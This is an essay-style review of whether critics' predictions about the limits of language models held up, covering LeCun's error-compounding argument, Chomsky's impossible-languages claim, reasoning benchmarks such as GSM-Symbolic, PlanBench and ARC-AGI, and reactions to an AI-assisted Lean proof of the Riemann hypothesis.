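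Reasoning models write long drafts before they answer, which should make their answers worse if each extra token added a risk of an error they couldn't correct. Yet GPT-5.4, which still writes one token at a time, did much better on logic puzzles with a little reasoning than with none. Results on long addition are closer to what LeCun expected. When Bie and colleagues told models to write only the answer, which left no room for corrections, accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer.

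A single long correct answer can't refute the formula, because a defender can always assume a smaller e. A model that gets half of its 10,000-token answers right would have an e of about 0.00007. But the formula does predict how accuracy changes with length. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so the same model should get only a quarter of its 20,000-token answers right, if the tasks are otherwise alike. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with one that allows recovery from errors. If the second fits better, he writes, the argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run". Whether LeCun was right also depends on what he meant by "factual". He was right if he meant that language models would never be free of error, since they still state falsehoods, but wrong if he meant that long answers would nearly always fail.

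LeCun made a more specific prediction on Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. By the following year chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. The flaw was probably in his premise. People seldom state the rule, but they write about cups on trays and luggage on carts, and a model can infer the rule from many such descriptions.

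That failure doesn't settle whether models understand the physical world well enough to control a robot's hand, for example. LeCun still thinks they don't. The Decoder reports a more recent debate in which his opponent, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, pointed to models that solve Math Olympiad problems absent from their training data. LeCun acknowledged that language models have superhuman textual knowledge, but he continued to argue that they lack a basic understanding of physical reality and to blame autoregressive prediction. He has kept the thesis, but it needs better support than the table example, since he had said that no amount of text would teach a model what happens in it.

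### Languages that no child could learn

In a New York Times essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) complained that language models can learn too much. Chomsky has long held that children master grammar from little evidence because an inborn "universal grammar" limits the languages they can learn. The essay argued that language models have no such limits and so learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

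The essay concludes from differences of this kind that language models reveal little about how people learn language, and also that the models have "ineradicable defects" that limit what they can do. If models could learn languages that people can't learn as easily as the ones people can, that would support the first conclusion but hardly the second, because learning more languages than a person can would not make a program worse at English.

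Chomsky and colleagues gave one clear example of what models would get wrong. They wrote that a program "may well" take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Today's chatbots interpret the sentence correctly. They also wrote that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that transformers trained on only 10 million words preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones more often than chance, even for patterns with no direct examples in the training text. The transformers were still close to chance on some kinds of question after 100 million words. These results count against Chomsky and colleagues' pessimism about data, but they don't show that the models have an explanation of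 why the sentences are grammatical.

There was little evidence for or against the claim about impossible languages. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) noted that Chomsky and his allies had cited a single experiment, on an older type of network. Kallini and colleagues made impossible languages by altering English text according to rules, then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each. In one language, every sentence's tokens came in random order. In another, all sentences with the same number of tokens were scrambled in the same way. Others reversed part or all of each sentence. The subtlest moved the marker for a singular or plural verb to four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". Linguists chose this sort of example because no known human grammar counts words that way.

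The main measure was perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the next token well. Models trained on ordinary English, or on a version very close to it, did better than those trained on the altered versions, and the random order was hardest. For the counting languages the overall differences were minimal, so the researchers tested how well GPT-2 predicted the markers themselves. It did best when the markers came right after the verb. It also learned to count, but less well. These results contradict the claim of "equal facility" for small GPT-2 models and these languages, all based on English.

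Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, pointed out a flaw in the counting test. The impossible language places the marker by counting, which also puts it far from the verb, while the comparison language places it next to the verb. GPT-2 may have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. A fairer comparison language would also separate the marker from the verb, but would use sentence structure to place it, for example after the verb's object, as in "He clean the bookshelf s with glee". The counting rule would give "He clean the bookshelf with glee s". Linguists claim that people can learn the structural rule but not the counting rule, and the original experiment didn't compare the two.

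Attempts to repeat the general finding have produced conflicting results. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) applied six alterations to each of nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about the number expected by chance. They acknowledged that the result might have been affected by their use of different tokenization and training settings from the original study. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) supported Kallini and colleagues' finding, reporting a final error measure of 0.83 for natural language against 1.63 and 1.81 for two impossible ones, but it trained only one model for each.

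Part of the disagreement may come from the word "facility", which can mean how well a model eventually learns a language or how quickly it learns it. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages in which the nearest few symbols give no clue to the next one. GPT-2 eventually came within 1% of the best possible score on all of them, but it took longer when the useful clues were farther away.

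Evidence from larger models is somewhat more favorable to Chomsky. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters on altered English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on the matching version of ordinary English, so a figure near zero means the altered language was about as easy for the models as ordinary English.

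| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Part of sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Same scramble for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to model size. Their figures are also consistent with another explanation, because the gaps differ much more between families of models than between small and large Qwen models. The Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text before the experiment. A model that already knows English can decode "He clean his very messy bookshelf s" as altered English, which is a different task from learning the language from nothing, as a child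 would. The random order stays hard because it follows no rule that a model could decode.

The claim about humans is also less secure than the essay implied. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes two of the few experiments on people. One taught Berber and an invented language with "impossible" elements to Christopher, an exceptionally gifted language learner. The other taught volunteers real and impossible rules of a foreign language and scanned their brains. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) notes that in a study of this kind, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. Chomsky's supporters can reply that adults solve such exercises as puzzles, without using their language faculty. If that reply is fair, it is also fair to ask whether a model that has already learned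 English treats an impossible language as a puzzle.

### How the two sides responded

A stroke in 2023 has kept Chomsky out of most of this dispute. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023), in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, kept to the broader thesis, objecting that neural networks are designed to depend on how people behave when they use language rather than on the grammar behind that behavior. His allies have conceded nothing. Johan Bolhuis and others call language models "useless for linguistics" in a commentary that Futrell and Mahowald quote. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that models often learn real and impossible languages equally well, and that the ones that are harder for them to learn are simply more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald answer that this misdescribes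 the 2024 experiment, in which every impossible version was harder to learn than English.

The other side has changed its position more. In 2024 Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and colleagues presented the experiment as a test of Chomsky's claim and said that their results "strongly challenge" it. After Ziv's results and Hunter's objection, Kallini and Potts acknowledged a "more mixed picture" in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025). They wrote that models are informative both when they match human learning and when they don't. Futrell and Mahowald now say that a model can be useful to linguists even if it also learns impossible languages, and that the question should turn "from a litmus test into a research program".

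This reframing is convenient, since it came after some of the tests had produced contrary results. It has some basis, because the 2024 paper had already expressed the hope of starting a line of research and called that more important than the main result. Still, if mixed results don't count against models as tools for studying language, the original result was weaker evidence that they are useful than it seemed in 2024.

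### Can anything refute a claim about understanding?

Bender and Koller's thesis is harder to refute than the other two. They predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", but they gave no general way to recognize such a test. So whenever a model passes a test, a defender can say that the test was not sensitive enough.

Bender and Koller also discussed a result that might have refuted them. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired sentences. If these programs ever became as accurate as those trained on translations, they wrote, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. In that case, they said, they would infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They were candid to say so beforehand, and the inference may be correct. But someone who reasons this way about every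 task will never count any success as evidence against the thesis.

A claim that better performance can't refute may still be meaningful. John Searle's "Chinese room", a 1980 thought experiment that Bender and Koller cite, describes a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that his answers look like those of someone who knows the language. Searle argued that the man understands nothing, and since the story assumes perfect answers, better answers can't refute it. Philosophers can still dispute the definition of understanding or whether the conclusion follows from the story. In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) calls the question irrelevant, since we don't ask whether a calculator knows what "1+2" truly means before we use it. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the sum, but it doesn't answer whether the calculator understands.

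Evidence from inside language models can help test the thesis that they are limited in principle, if the thesis makes a claim about how they work. Bolhuis and his co-authors contrast the models' "probabilistic nature" with the human mind's ability to build phrases within phrases. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can be probabilistic and also build such phrases. They cite experiments in which researchers find representations of sentence structure inside a model, alter them and observe how its output changes. Such experiments can refute the claim that a model tracks only which words tend to occur together, but not the claim that it lacks understanding, if understanding is defined as requiring a link to the world that no internal structure could supply.

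Bender and Koller's failed prediction about addition rested on the assumptions that language models understand nothing and that adding requires understanding. They can drop the second assumption and keep the first. But if language models understand nothing whatever they do, their lack of understanding is no reason to expect them to fail at any task.

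## Did experiments that found failures of reasoning hold up?

Other critics relied on experiments. They gave language models problems that the models shouldn't be able to solve from memory alone, and took low scores as evidence that the models don't reason. Four of these research programs became standard references for skeptics. Their results are easier to check than a claim about whether models understand, because other researchers can rerun the tests.

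### School mathematics with new names and numbers

By 2024 the best models correctly answered about 95% of GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The problems had been online for years, so models might have seen the answers in training. To check, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems, then tested 25 models on them.

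Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original 100 problems. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers in the problems lowered scores more than changing the names.

Accuracy fell most when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. On problems of this kind, labeled NoOp in the paper, GPT-4o answered 63.1% correctly and Phi-3-mini 18%.

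Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data. They also suggested that more training data would not improve the models' reasoning. They had little evidence for this beyond one experiment, in which extra training on moderately hard problems did not help Phi-3.5-mini with harder ones.

### The statistical objections

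The first detailed critique was ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov. They noted that each original score rests on only 100 problems, so a model that can solve 87% of such problems in the long run will often score anywhere from 80% to 94%. The Apple team had treated the original score as exact. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for chance variation in both the original and new scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did better. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

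They also noticed that the new problems might be harder. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template used numbers between 100 and 500. A model could plan the solution correctly and still make more mistakes adding the larger numbers.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues granted that their results were not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. But they kept their conclusion because they hold a different view of reasoning. They argued that someone who has truly understood a school problem will solve it whatever names it uses, so any variation in a model's answers is suspicious. They accepted that people vary too and believed this variation was extremely small, but they did not test any people.

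A fuller re-evaluation followed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the 25 models, all with openly available weights. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, since a model that finds one hard will probably find the others hard. They therefore fitted this equation to each model's answers:

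log(P / (1 − P)) = a + bV + u

P is the chance of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, u is the difficulty of the template, and a is a baseline. A negative b means the new versions are harder for that model than the originals. To see how far b might be due to luck, they refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time on a random draw of templates. The p-value is twice the share of refits in which b had the less common sign, so a low value means luck is an unlikely explanation.

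| Model | Original problems | New versions | p-value | p-value corrected for testing 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | 0.078 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 90.0% | 87.6% | 0.378 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 33.0% | 35.5% | 0.511 | 1.000 |

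Eight of the 20 models had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. About one in 20 tests should pass by luck, and after a standard correction for this, only Phi-2 still passed.

The other models may also have been affected, because a real drop of seven points can easily miss the threshold for statistical significance when there are only 100 templates. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of about five points across all 20, and independent chance variation in each model would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But all the models were tested on the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to be easy, every model would seem to decline.

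Długosz and colleagues then looked for causes and confirmed that the new versions contained larger numbers, although the original paper had said that the range did not increase significantly. To measure the effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, which roughly counts their digits, and included the total in the equation. The difference between old and new problems was then no longer significant in four of the eight models.

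Phi-2's results show how arithmetic errors can look like a failure of reasoning. When it wrote out its solutions in words under headings, its score fell from 63% on the original problems to 46% on the new ones. When it wrote a short program to do the calculations, it scored 63% on the original problems and 66.6% on the new ones. It could evidently work out the right steps for the new problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, however, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from training data, as the Apple team had proposed.

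The rerun also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original table, from 50% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b. Długosz and colleagues measured a drop from 48% to 47.7%. The original table gives 25.6% for two versions of that model, so it may contain a copying error. However, the rerun included no model above 27 billion parameters and did not test the effect of irrelevant remarks.

### Were the irrelevant remarks irrelevant?

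The NoOp results held up after the first critique, since Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop in every model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reran the test in March 2026 with 945 new problems, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in the same style because Apple had not released the originals. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on these than on ordinary problems, as models had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem with a remark that a sensible reader might take into account, such as a second price for the same item. On the remaining 117 problems, scores dropped by at most two points, which could be due to chance.

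GPT-4o was the same version that Apple had tested, so the result bears on the original finding as well as on newer models. It isn't conclusive, because a language model did the sorting and may have removed the very remarks that mislead language models. But when a second model sorted the problems less strictly and kept 36% of them, there was still no clear drop. Ambiguity also doesn't explain all the failures in the published examples. In the kiwi problem, the small kiwis clearly still count toward the total. In another problem, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices because the text mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year.

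Newer models handle some changes to a problem but not others. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that, on the same 100 problems, only GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, collapsed when the text contained distractions. For *GSM-SEM* (2026), researchers changed both the wording and the meaning of school problems, and GPT-4.1 lost between 3% and 12% of its accuracy, depending on how they filtered the new problems. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors still lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 15 percentage points on average when it reasoned at length, with the largest drop in school mathematics.

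Models of similar strength can also differ greatly on the same test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that scrambling the text of competition problems in 13 ways reduced accuracy by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. An inability shared by all language models can't explain a difference that large.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, by a team that included four of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong.

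The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero. The paper concludes that reasoning models can handle harder puzzles before they fail but "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations".

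*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days of the paper it criticized. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the models didn't have enough tokens to write out their answers. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for fifteen discs takes more than 300,000 tokens, and the experiment's limit was 64,000. Another objection was that the scoring program counted the models' answers as failures on unsolvable versions of a river-crossing puzzle. In that puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom, and there is no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people.

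Both objections are correct but explain only part of the collapse. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was already close to zero at that size. It also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves.

The failures at ten discs are harder to interpret. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and never corrects itself, has a 36% chance of listing 1,023 moves without an error and almost no chance of listing 32,767. This is LeCun's formula again, and its assumptions fit well here because the scoring allowed no errors. The models may therefore have failed because they were slightly unreliable at each step, even if they knew the method. The comment reported that several models could write a short program that solves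 the puzzle for fifteen discs, but this is weak evidence that they knew the method, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall. Accumulated errors are a less likely explanation for the failures on the river puzzle, because its solution is so short.

### Planning with disguised blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has tested whether language models can plan. His group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), first appeared under the title "Large Language Models Still Can't Plan". In its best-known tasks, a model is given several stacks of blocks and the rules for moving them, and must produce a series of moves that leads to a given arrangement. A program checks whether the plan works. A disguised version replaces "pick up", "stack" and similar terms with unrelated words, which keeps the logic the same but makes training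 text about stacking blocks no help.

GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. Kambhampati concluded that language models retrieve something that resembles a plan rather than planning, and the difference between the two results is good evidence that GPT-4 was doing this.

In September 2024, days after OpenAI released o1-preview, his group published *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The new model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, up from 62.6% for the best earlier model, and 52.8% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. The group called this "a quantum improvement". They also reported that the model solved fewer than a quarter of the problems needing at least 20 moves, while a conventional planning program solved every problem quickly and cheaply.

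The group therefore gave the new model full credit and kept the same standard. But the title preserves the old claim by putting o1 into a new class, "large reasoning models". The distinction had a basis, since OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering and earlier models answered almost at once. Still, o1 is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. If every model that learns to plan stops counting as a language model, no result can refute the claim that language models can't plan.

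Other planning tests showed smaller gains. *ACPBench* (2024) reports that o1 did notably better than the best ordinary models on multiple-choice questions about plans but no better on yes-or-no questions.

### A test built to resist memorization

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o got about 5%. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he wanted puzzles that stored knowledge alone would not solve. For years he cited low scores as evidence that making language models larger would not produce general intelligence.

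In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the test within its spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet announced the result himself. He called it a surprising and important advance, wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks as no earlier GPT model had, and told readers to update their intuitions about AI. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it might score below 30% on a forthcoming second version of the test.

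He had revised his view of what existing systems could do, but he kept his thesis about size. He argued that nobody could have got this score by enlarging GPT-4, and that o3 probably searched through many possible lines of reasoning. This was partly a guess, because OpenAI had not published the design. His prediction about the second version of the test came true in 2025, when the released o3 scored below 10% on it.

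AI systems also beat the later versions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 24.03% as the winning score in the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in December 2026. The best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Chen won the grand prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

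ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the designers wanted to test exploration, memory and planning, which fixed puzzles don't require. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported scores of up to 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and up to 99.9% with software that keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with software that keeps its reasoning.

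At the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard version of the software and 99.9% with the other. In July OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long histories tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Some of the early failures therefore happened because the setup discarded most of the models' reasoning between moves, a handicap that the human players didn't have.

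### Two kinds of error

An experiment that finds a failure of reasoning can mislead because its measurement was flawed, or because people applied a sound result about some models to all of them. Some findings have neither problem and still hold.

| Finding | Assessment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New names and numbers alone lower most models' scores | Flawed measurement: the numbers were also larger, and 100 original problems were too few |
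| Irrelevant remarks cause huge drops | Probably flawed in part: many such remarks may be ambiguous, but some of the errors were real |
| Current models can't reason logically | Generalized too far, mainly from small models |
| Reasoning models score zero on the hardest puzzles | Flawed where the puzzle was impossible or the answer too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails a river puzzle with an 11-move solution | Still holds for that model |
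| Language models can't plan | Sound for GPT-4 and similar models, but generalized too far |
| Models without long reasoning did badly on the first ARC-AGI | Still holds for the models tested |
| Changes to a problem's text lower scores | Still holds for some leading models, to very different degrees |

Readers could have found the flawed measurements at once, without a better model. One template was based on a problem with 62 toys but started its range at 100, and six pairs can't cross the river under the puzzle's rules. Overly broad claims are usually harder to catch because it may take a new model to refute them, as o1 did for planning. But the Apple team's own table contained a counterexample to its claim about "current" models. When the team made the problems harder by adding two relevant clauses, o1-preview still got 94% right.

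## How did critics respond when AI proved famous theorems?

By late 2026 AI had proved several theorems that nobody had proved before, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Critics can suspect that a language model did well on a benchmark because it had seen the answers in training, but that can't explain a new proof. If a computer has checked every step, they can't blame lenient grading either.

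Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. In its simplest form, it is the claim that the number of primes up to n never differs from a certain smooth estimate by much more than √n. A Lean proof is written as computer code, which a program called Lean checks step by step against the rules of logic.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and reached a gold-medal score. The organizers already had solutions to those problems, but in 2026 AI moved on to open problems. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid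 dynamics in September. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

In August Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had found a new result on a related question about primes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stated that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By October AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to about n^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis would limit it to about n^(1/2). Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent proofs by AI.

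On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code with no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it.

Nobody has to read the code to check the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four checks for Lean proofs written by AI, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that this proof passed all four. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge could not word it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and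 several checkers accepted the proof. Huxiu's *Lean社区通过“形式化验证* (2026) notes that Claude wrote one of those checkers, but the result doesn't depend on it because the others also accepted the proof.

KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Buzzard had published his list only nine days before the communities applied it. He could not have shaped it to favor or undermine this proof.

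### What forecasters had expected

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as late as July and at about 2035 just before the announcement, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The forecasts didn't rule out an early date, but they show that the proof surprised most of the people who had thought about the question. Claude also thought an early proof was very unlikely. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof within about 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

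Within a week, traders raised the odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the Clay problems, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but that the traders overreacted.

Two years earlier, in November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. No model could solve more than 2% of them, and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *o3, Oh My* that OpenAI's o3 solved 25% of the problems the following month. But Tao had been describing the hardest ones, and his forecast may still have been right about those. Elliot Glazer, who worked on the benchmark, explained that its problems range from Olympiad to research level, and he thought o3 probably still struggled with the hardest.

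### Marcus's response

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) praised the result but argued that people had misinterpreted it. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work and that it relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in fields such as medicine. He saw it, like Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, as an amazing feat that didn't generalize to much else.

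His point about tools fits an argument he had made since 2020 for combining neural networks with systems that work by explicit rules. Lean is such a system, so Marcus can fairly count the proof as support for that approach. It is less clear that he can count it as evidence against language models, because Lean checks ideas but doesn't supply them.

Marcus also wrote that verifiable methods had helped more with mathematics than with other subjects, "Exactly as I predicted in 2024", and linked to a social media post from that December. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, an essay published the day after OpenAI unveiled o3, Marcus (2024) expected the model to be reliable for some kinds of problems and not for others. He thought it might work where developers could generate many practice problems in advance, but said he had seen "zero evidence" that it could work reliably on open-ended ones.

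Judging by that essay, Marcus did predict uneven progress before it happened, but for a different reason. He mentions the supply of practice problems but not formal verification. The two are connected, because a formal checker lets developers create practice problems and grade the answers automatically. But he had linked o3's success to problems that were "somewhat predictable", and the route to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not, so the ability reached further than he had suggested, even within mathematics. His 2026 essay also doesn't compare progress in mathematics with progress in any other field, so it can't show that mathematics gained more.

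In the 2024 essay Marcus complained that people seldom draw "lines in the sand in advance", and pointed to tests for AGI that he had published in 2022 with an offer to bet on them. One of his predictions was that in 2029 AI would still be unable to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could check. Claude and Alpöge have now done this for an argument that fills 250,000 pages in prose. Formalizing their own argument isn't quite the same task as formalizing other people's papers, but the prediction now looks much less safe. Marcus's response to the proof doesn't mention this prediction, although it was the most relevant one he had made.

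One of Marcus's criticisms was wrong when he made it. He wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts. But Alpöge's announcement, which Marcus linked to, describes new ideas from Fourier analysis and a new way to use "theta lifts", a method of carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another. Marcus could have said instead that mathematicians had not yet had time to judge how useful these ideas are elsewhere.

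### Did AI need a human guide?

Marcus wrote that, as far as he could tell, "current AI could not have done it on its own". Alpöge confirmed in a letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, that he played a large part. He chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The step he singles out came from Claude. An older argument, which settles a simpler version of the hypothesis, uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition, but Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of theta lifts about √X links long, where X is the length of the sum over primes that the proof has to control. Maier reports that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the proof, which would be odd if Alpöge had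 directed every step.

Marcus is therefore right that AI did not prove the hypothesis alone, but its success with a guide doesn't show that it could not have succeeded without one. The best evidence that it could not comes from August, when Anthropic asked for a proof and got only a lesser result. But that was one attempt, perhaps with a weaker model. Marcus also argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide it. That standard is too high if AGI means AI as capable as a person, because hardly anyone could have proved the theorem, even with a guide.

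Alpöge's account also calls for caution. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing unfortunate and denied a commercial motive. Even a sympathetic number theorist who blogs as Persiflage could not say how much of the achievement came from Alpöge's skill and how much from his access to better models and more computing power. Persiflage (2026) first wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge had in effect found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf. When a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that this understated Alpöge's role and added, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement."

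### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. A person who understands a proof can check it without having to trust anyone. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that formal proofs, which a machine can check, are widely regarded as the gold standard. On the usual view, an ordinary proof establishes its conclusion because someone could in principle turn it into a formal one. But they suggest that the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians "to articulate a new ideal".

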